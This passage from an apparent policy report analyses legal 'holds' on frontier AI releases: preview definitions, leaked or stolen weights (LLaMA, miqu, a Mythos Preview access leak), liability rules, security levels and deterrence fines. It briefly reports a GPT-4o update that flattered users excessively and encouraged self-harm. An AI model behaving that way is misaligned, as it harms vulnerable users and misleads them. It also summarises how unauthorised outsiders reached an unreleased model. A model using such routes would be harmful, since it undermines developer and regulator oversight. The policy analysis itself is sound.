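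Payment does not distinguish a preview from a release either, since Anthropic charged for both. But a developer that earns the full price from a preview has less reason to keep it small. FDA rules address a similar problem. Companies need permission to charge for most experimental drugs in trials, and the charge can cover only certain costs. An AI law could limit preview fees to the cost of running the model.

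The number of users is a better guide at the extremes, since giving access to 200 organisations is plainly different from giving it to hundreds of millions of people. But any exact limit would be arbitrary, and a developer could easily get around a limit on organisations by choosing very large ones. It would make more sense to limit the number of people with accounts.

The clearest difference between the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 releases is vetting. Anthropic selected the organisations that could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was open to the general public. It matters even more whether the weights leave the developer's control, because one careless or dishonest recipient of the weights could make the model available to everyone.

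These comparisons suggest starting with a broad definition, under which any access for people outside the developer is a release. Government testers would be exempt, and so would a preview that met all of these conditions:

- the developer can cut off every user at once, and no user receives the weights
- the authority receives the list of organisations in advance and can reject any of them
- each organisation passes checks on its purpose and security, and the total number of individual users stays below a limit
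- the developer logs all use and charges no more than its costs

The exemption should apply only after the developer has given the authority access to the model and started the hold. Otherwise a developer could keep a model in preview indefinitely and never submit it for review. If legislators want officials to see the model first, as under the executive order, they could reserve the first week of the hold for government testers.

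Under this rule, the preview on March 8 would be lawful if it met the conditions. The violation would begin on March 15, when the developer put the model on the comparison site, and the fine would be $16 million. If the developer had added a company to the March 8 preview without telling the authority, the fine would start a week earlier. That would be harsh for a clerical error, so the law could give a developer one day to report the mistake and remove the company, provided the model's weights had not left the developer's control.

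## Leaked and stolen models during a hold

A model can reach outsiders during a hold without the developer deciding to release it. An employee may post the weights online, or a hacker may steal them. If the developer is never liable for these releases, a company that wants to launch early could stage a leak and blame someone else. But making the developer liable every time could leave a careful company owing millions of dollars because it was robbed.

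### Four kinds of leak

A leak can reveal information about a model without releasing the model itself. In March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that Anthropic had exposed information about its plans in an unsecured data store. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*, a default setting had made nearly 3,000 uploaded files public. The files described the model but did not let anyone use it, so a leak like this should not count as a breach of a hold.

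A leak of access is more serious. On the day in April when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly gained access to it. They guessed where the model was by combining information from an earlier leak with the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, citing Bloomberg). About two weeks later they were still using it, though not for cyberattacks. Access like this makes a model available only until the developer finds and closes the route.

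When an insider or a partner posts the weights, the model becomes permanently available to everyone. An outsider who steals the weights may instead keep them secret, so that only the thief can use the model. This could still be worse than publication if the thief is a criminal gang that wants to use the model before defenders know it exists.

Distillation differs from all four because distillers collect a model's answers and never obtain its weights. During a hold, they would first need access to a preview. In September 2026, American agencies warned that six companies based in China had copied abilities from leading American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

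### LLaMA

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered researchers a family of language models called LLaMA. Applicants had to accept a noncommercial licence, as *Runaway LLaMA* describes, and Meta approved them case by case. Successful applicants could download the weights to their own computers.

A week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then open to the public. One user proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it defended its decision to share the model with researchers.

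Meta also sent takedown notices. On March 20, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, the original and its copies. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, *Legal issue(s)*, a notice by osanseviero, announced an investigation of another Meta request and invited both sides to comment publicly. Meta's notices made LLaMA harder to find on well-known sites. But the original link used BitTorrent, which lets people copy files directly from each other's computers, so no single host could take the files down.

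In June 2023, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta about the "leak" of its LLaMA model, putting the word in quotation marks. They argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", given how little it had done to protect the files. They also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. That gives Meta a possible motive for tolerating a leak, but it is not evidence that Meta arranged one. The senators asked how many researchers had received the weights and how Meta had vetted those researchers. An authority would need to ask the same questions after a leak during a hold.

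### The Mistral model posted as "miqu"

Around January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. People soon noticed that the model used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French developer, and that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had posted the model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Some users had suspected Mistral of leaking it as a publicity stunt. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The copy was watermarked with a hidden mark of its origin. It was also quantised, or stored with less precise numbers so that it could run on cheaper computers.

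Mensch commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. In the discussion that followed, *Might consider attribution*, users reported converting the model back to a format suitable for further training. One asked Mistral to release the whole thing "now that the cat is out of the bag", and another pointed out that the company could have had the files removed but had let them stay.

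Mistral had little reason to fight the leak, since the model was old and the attention was flattering. During a hold, though, the same response would be a serious problem. A developer that hopes to publish its weights anyway has no commercial reason to have leaked copies removed, so the authority needs its own power to demand removal.

### Security failures since 2025

No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026, though there have been other security failures, including the two at Anthropic. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge concerns intercepting conversations, and OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording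 device*). As of mid-October, no plea had been reported, and prosecutors had not alleged that a foreign government directed the engineer (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*).

The absence of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none occurred. A spy has no reason to announce a theft, and the victim may prefer not to disclose it. In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum where staff discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of it from the press the next year, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The hacker is not believed to have obtained algorithms or customer data, so the loss was far smaller than a theft of model weights would be. Still, OpenAI's silence makes it unwise to rely on voluntary disclosure.

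### One leak under three rules

Suppose a cloud company hosts the model for the developer during the same hold, which runs through March 30 and carries a fine of $1 million a day. On March 11, one of the cloud company's engineers copies the weights and posts them online. The leak lasts for 20 days of the hold, so the fine would be $20 million.

Under strict liability, the developer owes the $20 million because the model became available, however good its security was. Under negligence, it owes the money only if its security fell below a required standard. If the law punishes only intentional leaks, it owes nothing unless the authority proves that the developer wanted the leak.

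The choice of rule affects how much a developer spends on security. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 10% chance of leaking during the hold if the developer takes no special precautions. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights costs $1 million and cuts the chance to 4%. Also limiting how fast data can leave the servers costs another $700,000 and cuts it to 2%. The table adds the cost of these measures to the developer's expected fine, assuming that the standard for good security requires both.

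| Measures bought | Strict liability | Liability for poor security | Liability for intent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $0 |
| Two-person approval | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $1.0 million |
| Both | $2.1 million | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |

A developer that considered only these costs would buy one measure under strict liability, two under liability for poor security, and none if liability depended only on intent. Liability for poor security leads to the most protection in this example because a developer that meets the standard avoids the whole fine. Strict liability could also lead the developer to buy both measures if the fine were larger. With a $100 million fine, the second measure would reduce the developer's expected fines by $2 million and cost only $700,000.

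The numbers are invented, and real developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect weights that are very expensive to train. Strict liability also rewards a developer for finding precautions that no regulator has thought of, an advantage the table leaves out. Under a fixed standard, a developer gains nothing by doing more than the standard requires.

Strict liability discourages honest reporting the most. A developer that discovers a theft nobody else knows about can report it and owe $20 million, or say nothing and hope that nobody finds out. Under a negligence rule, a developer with good security can report the theft without fear, but one with poor security still has a reason to hide it. It may also avoid investigating suspicious activity so that it doesn't create evidence against itself. A rule that punishes only intentional leaks lets a developer safely report a leak it did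 not intend, but gives it no reason to prevent the next one.

Punishing only intent also makes staged leaks easiest to get away with. An executive could hint to a friendly customer that nobody would mind if the weights appeared online, and the authority would struggle to prove it. The suspicions about Meta and Mistral show how hard it is to tell a staged leak from a real one. Strict liability avoids this problem because the developer is liable whether or not the leak was staged. Under a negligence rule, a developer could formally meet the standard and still encourage a leak, so the law would need a separate, heavier penalty for intentional leaks.

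The temptation is probably limited to developers that plan to publish their weights, because a company that sells hosted access would give away its main product by leaking them. The law could reduce the temptation by keeping the hold in force after a leak, so that the developer could not use the leak as a reason to launch its own service early.

It seems best to hold the developer liable for poor security and to penalize intentional leaks more heavily. Since the developer has most of the evidence, it should have to prove that its security met the standard. A fixed fine would also suit leaks better than a daily fine, which would total only $2 million for the same leak on March 29.

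### Correcting a mistake that cannot be undone

American merger officials usually seek no fine the first time a company accidentally fails to file a required notification, if it corrects the mistake promptly. The company must submit the notification, explain what went wrong and describe how it will prevent another failure. Officials are less lenient the second time. In 2013 the investment company Berkshire Hathaway missed a filing for shares in the insurer Symetra, corrected the mistake and paid no fine. Later that year it missed another filing, for shares in the building-materials maker USG, and paid a fine of $896,000 in 2014.

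This leniency makes sense for mergers because a late filing still achieves most of its purpose. Officials can examine the deal and sue to undo it if they find a problem. The leniency also encourages companies to report violations that officials might never have noticed.

A developer can correct leaked access in much the same way, by cutting off the intruders, giving the authority its logs and closing the route they used. Nobody can then keep using the model. Waiving the fine for a first accident would be reasonable if the intruders did no serious harm.

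A developer can do less to correct a leak once people have copied the weights. It can still ask websites to remove them, which slows their spread among casual users. It can also give the authority's testers immediate access, if they don't already have it, and warn the people most at risk. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the companies that maintain widely used software need to know at once that attackers may have it. These steps deserve a reduced fine, but the law should not promise to forgive every first leak, because the first leak of a dangerous model could be a disaster, unlike a first missed merger filing, which is usually harmless.

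### The duty to report stolen weights

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill with the emergency orders, would require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The bill defines these to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, as well as their modification or exfiltration (removal from the developer's systems). A developer would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

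The reports would be confidential, and members of the public could submit them too. That could help when an employee or outside researcher notices a theft that the developer wants to keep quiet.

A missed report carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If a hold law combined this penalty with the $20 million fine for a leak, a developer that concealed a theft for a year after the reporting deadline would risk up to $385 million. At that maximum, hiding the theft would be cheaper on average than reporting it only if the chance of discovery was below about 5%. The reporting penalty could therefore offset much of the temptation to stay silent, if courts imposed close to the maximum.

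The duty has gaps, however. It covers access to the weights, so it would probably not cover people who used a hosted model through a contractor's account, as in the Mythos Preview case. It also binds only the developer, so a cloud company that discovered the theft of a customer's model would not have to tell anyone under this clause, though its contract might require it to tell the developer. For a hold, the duty should cover any unauthorised use of the model and bind everyone who has a copy of the weights.

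The bill has no separate fine for losing the weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, which does not naturally cover theft. But large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unpublished weights. A developer that ignored its framework could face the same daily penalty, even if nothing was stolen. This is a form of liability for poor security, though the developer writes much of the standard, subject to federal minimum requirements.

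### RAND's security levels

Those requirements need some measure of good security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels. Each one describes the attackers that a developer's defences should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
- SL3: criminal gangs and insiders
- SL4: most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies
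- SL5: those agencies' highest-priority operations

SL3 would be a sensible minimum during a hold because it covers insiders, the best-documented danger. The Mistral leak came from a customer's employee, and LLaMA probably leaked through someone with authorised access. A developer that met SL3 and still lost its weights to a foreign intelligence agency would owe nothing. Requiring SL5 immediately would be unrealistic. If no company could meet the standard, every theft would lead to a fine, and the negligence rule would become strict liability in practice.

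The security levels alone would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta gave the weights to researchers and its own defences hardly mattered. The standard should therefore apply wherever a copy of the weights is kept, and developers should have to limit the number of copies.

The standard also needs regular updates, because attackers have changed since RAND published it. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. An attacker with a similar model could search a developer's systems the same way, so defences that could stop a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop one now. The SL5 Task Force, a separate group, has since been working out detailed requirements for the highest of RAND's levels.

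### Other people who could be liable

The person who leaks the weights is the most obvious target. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States, with a maximum sentence of 10 years for an individual, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. Few engineers could pay a $20 million fine, so the threat of prison probably matters more to them, but it will not deter someone beyond the reach of American courts.

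A preview partner or cloud company can pay if held liable for a leak. In the example, the cloud company employed the engineer and controlled the computers, so it was better placed than the developer to prevent the leak. The law could make both the developer and the cloud company liable and let them divide the cost by contract. A different watermark in each partner's copy would help investigators identify which copy leaked, though someone who altered the weights might remove the watermark.

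Hosting sites should be liable only if they keep the files up after receiving a notice to remove them, because they cannot check every upload and may not recognise an unreleased model. Meta's notices relied on copyright, but American courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. Only the copyright owner or its agent can send a copyright notice, so this method also fails when the developer doesn't mind the leak. A hold law should let the authority send its own notices, with a short deadline for removal and a quick appeal for sites that receive one by mistake.

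A model could also leak from the government, since S. 5061 and S. 2938 could both give an agency the model's weights. Even agencies with excellent security lose secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts traced to the NSA, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

A developer should owe no fine if the reviewer's copy leaks. The developer might also want compensation for the loss of its product. People can sue the federal government for damages only where Congress has allowed it, so a hold law would need to state whether developers can claim compensation. Leaks would be less of a risk if the government held no copy. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require their compliance auditors to work on the developer's premises and forbid them to copy materials. Government testers could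 work under similar rules, except for tests they can run only on classified systems.

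## How large a fine would have to be to deter a breach

A developer that launches early on purpose has probably compared the likely fine with what it expects to gain, as Illumina apparently did. The standard theory of such decisions comes from an essay that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the essay, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. For a company that cares only about its average result, a fine deters a breach when

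p × F > G

For a premature release, the terms mean:

- G, the gain, is the extra profit from launching early instead of waiting for the hold to end
- F, the penalty, is the amount the developer actually pays, which may be well below the legal maximum
- p is the chance that the developer ends up paying

A guaranteed fine of $50 million and a 50% chance of a $100 million fine deter a risk-neutral company equally. A company that enjoys risk responds more to the chance of a fine than to its size. Becker cited data on seven serious crimes suggesting that offenders usually behave this way. If the founders of AI companies do too, making a fine more likely would deter them more than raising the daily rate.

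Becker sought the policy with the lowest total loss to society, counting the harm, the offender's gain and the expense of enforcement, even if it left some offences undeterred. By that standard, a company whose gain exceeds the harm should sometimes commit the offence and pay the fine. That standard works badly for a hold, because nobody knows how harmful a model is until the testers have examined it. The fine should therefore exceed the developer's gain, whether or not the model later turns out to be safe.

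The probability of a penalty, p, is below 1 even for an open-weight release, which everyone sees within hours. The authority still has to show who published the weights, show that the model needed a hold, and collect the money. If it has a 90% chance of bringing a case and a 90% chance of winning it, p is 81%. If officials discover only one in ten quiet previews, p for a preview is at most 10%.

### Twenty days early

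Suppose a developer launches a hosted model after ten days of a 30-day hold, so the fine covers the remaining 20 days. The table compares the total fine with the revenue of the two leading American developers in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI took in $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), or about $109 million a day. Anthropic reported $17 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), or about $185 million a day.

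| Daily rate | Fine for 20 days | Time OpenAI takes to earn it | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $53,088 (merger law) | $1.06 million | 14 minutes | 8 minutes |
| $100,000 (S. 5061) | $2 million | 26 minutes | 16 minutes |
| $1 million (S. 2938) | $20 million | 4.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| $10 million (FRONTIER Act, emergency orders) | $200 million | 44 hours | 26 hours |

The last two columns are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). The two Senate rates are minimums.

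G includes only the extra profit from launching early. Total revenue would overstate the incentive to launch early, because the developer would have earned most of that revenue from its existing models anyway.

### What a 20-day lead is worth

Nobody has published an estimate of this, so the following one rests on assumptions:

- the developer normally sells $100 million a day, slightly less than OpenAI
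- the new model raises sales by 10% from the day it launches
- the developer keeps half of the extra revenue after paying for the computing that serves it
- competitors make the model obsolete on the same date either way, so launching 20 days early adds 20 days of sales
- the lead brings no lasting benefit, and breaking the law costs the developer no customers or contracts

The gain is then 20 × $100 million × 10% × 50%, or $100 million. That is $5 million for each day of the hold that the developer skips.

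The 10% is a guess. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third, or about 9% every 20 days. The Straits Times linked the growth to new models, but also to lower prices and AI agents. Anthropic's run-rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year, rose by $10 billion in October to about $81 billion, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That is also about 9% every 20 days. A single model probably doesn't explain all of this growth, though one that overtakes its competitors could cause a sudden jump.

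The 50% figure is no more certain. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109% in the third quarter, which means the company spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. But a developer has to pay for research and training no matter when it launches, so those costs do not reduce the gain from launching early.

### The rate that would deter

Under these assumptions, the gain and the fine both grow by a fixed amount each day, so the length of the violation does not affect the daily rate needed. A developer that was certain to pay in full would wait if the rate was above $5 million a day. The rate has to be higher if the developer might escape the fine or settle for less. KKR and XCL both settled for well below the legal maximum. If a developer has an 80% chance of having to pay, and expects to pay half the maximum if it does, the rate must exceed $12.5 million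 a day.

The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger model. Its last column shows the turnover fine that would deter the same developer, as a share of the previous year's sales. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about 2.6 times what it had been a year earlier. At that growth rate, a developer that now sells $36.5 billion a year would have sold about $14 billion the year before.

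| Extra sales from the new model | Gain from 20 days | Daily rate needed if payment is certain and full | Daily rate needed with an 80% chance of paying half | Maximum turnover fine needed with an 80% chance of paying half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | $1 million | $2.5 million | 0.4% |
| 10% | $100 million | $5 million | $12.5 million | 1.8% |
| 30% | $300 million | $15 million | $37.5 million | 5.4% |

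The merger rate and the S. 5061 minimum are far too low to deter a breach in any row. A rate of $10 million a day would deter the developer in the middle row if payment were certain, but not if it expected to settle for half. The 10% turnover cap in EU merger law is high enough in all three rows, while the AI Act's 3% cap is too low for the strongest model.

A cap on fines deters companies only if they expect the authority to use it. A fine of 0.1% of turnover, like Canon's, would cost this developer $14 million, so it would release even the weakest model early. A fine of about 1%, like Altice's, would cost it $140 million. That is more than the $100 million gain in the middle row, but it would deter an early release only if the chance of paying were above 71%.

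Payment can also come years late, as it did in the XCL case. If a developer can earn 10% a year on its money, a $100 million fine due in three years costs it about $75 million today.

Deterring a quiet preview takes a high daily fine because the preview may go undetected. Suppose it adds only 1% to sales and earns $10 million in profit over 20 days. If officials find one preview in ten, the fine has to exceed $100 million, or $5 million a day, as much as for a fully visible public launch. If audits caught half of all previews, $1 million a day would be enough. With a hosted model, catching a preview early also lets the authority stop it. It would therefore be a false economy to catch few offenders and fine them heavily, which Becker's theory implies can save an authority money.

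### When the lead lasts

The estimate leaves out any benefit that continues after the hold would have ended, such as customers a developer might win by being first and then keep. If those customers were worth $50 million no matter how early the launch, the fine would have to be $7.5 million a day to deter a developer from launching 20 days early, and $30 million a day to deter one from launching two days early to beat a competitor. A daily fine alone is therefore weakest against short violations, so a law could add a fixed sum for any breach.

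Share prices could matter more than sales. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was aiming to go public at $1.4 trillion. If launching before a funding round raised OpenAI's valuation by 0.1%, its shareholders would gain $1.25 billion. Deterring that would take a fine of $62.5 million a day, even if the company were certain to pay it. Investors might instead lower their valuation of the company because it broke the law, so this figure illustrates how uncertain G is and should not serve as a target.

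AI companies also compete to automate their own research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's core business plan depends on automating research, and that the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. A lead of a few weeks in this race could in principle be worth far more than the sales it brings, but a developer keeps that lead during a hold if its staff can still use the model for research. Launching early adds little to the lead beyond money and data from users.

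Lawmakers could avoid estimating the gain in advance by tying the fine to what the developer earned. For example, the penalty could be the larger of the daily fine and three times the revenue from the model during the hold. Billing records would show that revenue for a hosted model. The method fails for published weights, which people can download for free, and it does not count any rise in the company's valuation.

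### Developers that cannot pay

A violator can't pay more than it has, so a fine larger than its assets deters no more than a fine equal to them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who would be liable for $100,000 after causing an accident. That person has no more reason to be careful than if the liability were $30,000. Likewise, an electric company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it could never pay more than $100 million.

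The largest AI developers could easily pay the $200 million fine. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so the fine would take about 0.15% of it. But a start-up with $30 million that published a model's weights early could pay only three days' fines at $10 million a day. After that, further fines would give it no reason to comply, and doubling the rate would only use up its money sooner. A richer company could exploit this by releasing a model through a subsidiary with little money, so the law should make the parent company liable too.

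Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Proper care removes the liability altogether under negligence, so even a party that could not pay the full damages may find it worthwhile to take that care. This strengthens the case for judging leaks by the quality of a developer's security. A negligence rule does not help with deliberate launches, because no amount of care excuses them.

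Another approach is to keep out parties that could not pay. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines rules that require parties to have a minimum level of assets or an insurance policy before taking part in a risky activity. Such rules may improve decisions about risk, but may also exclude people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Insurance improves precautions when insurers can observe them, but can weaken them otherwise.

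For AI, insurance would suit leaks better than deliberate launches, since insurers do not normally cover intentional wrongdoing. For launches, a deposit would work better, which the developer would pay when the hold starts and get back when it ends. The authority would then have no trouble collecting a fine, but a developer that never notified anyone would not pay the deposit. Injunctions and personal penalties for executives are the main ways to act against such a developer.

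### Developers beyond reach

A developer that has enough money to pay a fine can still avoid paying it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose distinguishing defendants who lack money from "disappearing" defendants, who escape being caught. Economists had often treated the two as the same. In Becker's condition, a lack of money limits the fine, F, while escape lowers the chance of payment, p. A larger fine can make up for a low chance of payment, unless that chance is zero, but it can't make up for a lack of money.

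Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which have published the weights of many of their models, come close to that last case. American officials would see a premature release immediately and know who was responsible. But courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, so the authority could collect only from property or business within reach of American courts. A company that gives its weights away and earns its money in China has little of either within their reach. A larger fine based on worldwide turnover would be no easier to collect.

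The authority has more power over American companies that host or resell a Chinese model. It could forbid cloud companies from offering any frontier model that had not completed a hold. The Chinese developer would lose some American business, but people could still download the weights and run the model themselves.

Foreign competition also affects developers that the authority can fine. Suppose a Chinese company is about to publish a comparable model while an American developer has 20 days of its hold left. The American developer may permanently lose customers if it waits, so it has more to gain from breaking the rule. Letting the authority shorten the hold in such cases would be sensible.

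China may restrict some releases itself. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies but exempted technology already public through open-source releases or papers (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The exemption is reasonable, but it may encourage developers to publish early. A company that expected controls on its next model could avoid them by publishing the weights before the rules took effect. The draft rules would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, giving companies a continuing reason to prefer open release. There is no evidence yet that any developer has published early to avoid the controls.

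A similar exemption would do more damage in a hold law. A developer could publish its weights on the tenth day and argue that the model was now public, so the hold no longer applied. To prevent this, legislators could exempt only models that were public before a fixed date, such as the day the bill was introduced, and models that their developers later published lawfully.

### When a fine becomes a price

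A fine that is too small may be worse than none. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents arrived late, a teacher had to stay with their children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and left the other four as a control group.

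Parents who came at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time. A month of day care cost 1,400 shekels. The centres dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
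| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations. One is that parents had felt they were imposing on a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The other is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and for all they knew a centre might have expelled their child. Once the fine was introduced, they inferred that a few shekels was the worst penalty they faced.

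The result may not apply directly to AI companies, because the offence was mild, detection was certain and the fine was small. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledged that a large enough fine would eventually reduce lateness. The study covered only ten centres in one part of one city, and the people deciding were parents, not executives advised by lawyers.

A small fine could weaken deterrence by removing a company's uncertainty about the consequences of a breach. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it did not know what would happen if it refused. It might have lost federal contracts or faced export controls. A law whose only sanction was $53,088 a day would replace that uncertainty with a known and trivial fine. Congress could reduce this danger by stating that paying the fine neither makes the release lawful nor limits the government's other powers.

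By contrast, late pick-ups fell after a French town began charging for them. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied 32 municipal children's centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which introduced the charge in January 2013. The monthly average fell from about 159 late pick-ups in 2012 to 96 in 2013, or by nearly 40%. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents beforehand and stressed the burden on staff rather than the cost.

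This penalty resembles a daily fine based on turnover, backed by a power to stop the release. The comparison is encouraging but weak, because the town introduced all these features together, so nobody can tell which of them worked, and because the study compared one year with the next without a control group.

### Do fines deter companies?

Research on corporate crime is more relevant than research on day care, and it gives limited support to relying on fines alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of efforts to deter corporate crime through laws, punitive sanctions and regulatory policy. Of the measures used singly, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent and significant effect.

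An earlier review that Schell-Busey co-authored (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) covered inspections by regulators as well as punishments and new laws. Inspections can catch a violation while it is happening, whereas a fine comes after the case is finished. This is a reason to give the authority access to a developer's records during the hold and keep the fine as a backup.

The 2016 result does not mean that fines fail to deter, because a study can miss a real effect if it has few cases or if the fines it covers are small. Most companies in such research never faced a fine close to 10% of their turnover. Illumina did and was not deterred, but it had good grounds to dispute the fine.

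### The case against very large fines

Large fines can make developers too cautious. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that an update needs no hold, and the fine for an unreported release is $10 million a day until the developer notifies the authority. If officials decided a year later that the update did need a hold, the developer would owe $3.65 billion. A 5% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $182.5 million, which is more than the $150 million in profit the developer would lose by waiting 30 days at $5 million a day. The developer would therefore wait, and users would get the update a month late, even though the wait was probably unnecessary. A quick and binding answer on whether the update was covered would solve most of this problem.

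A fixed rate also falls hardest on small developers, which is the best argument for basing the fine on sales. On the same assumptions, a company with $50 million in yearly sales would gain about $137,000 by launching 20 days early, or less than $7,000 a day. A fine of $10 million a day would equal its yearly sales in five days. If developers were certain to pay in full, even the merger rate of $53,088 would deter any with yearly sales below about $390 million. Deterring OpenAI or Anthropic would take rates roughly a hundred times higher.

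Raising the maximum fine, F, can also lower the chance that a company pays it, p. A company facing a $2 million fine may settle within weeks, but one facing $2 billion has a strong reason to appeal for years. If p falls as F rises, doubling F less than doubles p × F.

American courts also limit fines. In United States v. Bajakajian (1998), the government tried to keep $357,144 in lawful cash that a traveller had failed to report when leaving the country. The Supreme Court ruled that taking all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence and would violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. A developer that failed to report a harmless model could make a similar argument. The government could answer that nobody knew the model was harmless, which is why the law required a hold.

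The U.S. Supreme Court has not decided whether the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines protects companies. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, in a case about Dami Hospitality, a motel company that had been fined a daily amount totaling $841,200 for not carrying workers' compensation insurance. The court said that judges should decide whether each day's fine is excessive, rather than the total, and should consider the company's ability to pay. If other courts agreed, a high daily fine would be easier to justify for a large developer than for a start-up that committed the same violation.

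The need to preserve access to the courts also limits how large the fine can be. In Ex parte Young (1908), the Supreme Court struck down penalties so heavy that railway companies could not risk breaking a Minnesota law to test whether it was valid. A developer that believes its hold is unlawful could face the same problem, so a fast court ruling on the hold matters more as the fine grows.

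## Open-weight releases and measures that act before the weights are out

A fine can deter a developer from publishing a model's weights, just as it can deter an early hosted launch, if the developer expects to pay more than it would gain. But a developer that publishes anyway can never withdraw the weights, so a daily fine can't make it end the violation sooner, and a cure period like the one in S. 5061 is useless to it.

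In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have reversed. That model is open-weight and has more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

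### When a daily fine should stop

Suppose a hold runs from March 1 through March 30, the fine is $10 million a day, and a developer publishes its weights on March 21. A law could stop the fine at one of three points.

If the fine runs until the hold would have ended, the developer owes $100 million for ten days. Both sides can calculate this amount in advance, which helps in court. But a developer that publishes on March 29 owes only $20 million, although its release is just as permanent.

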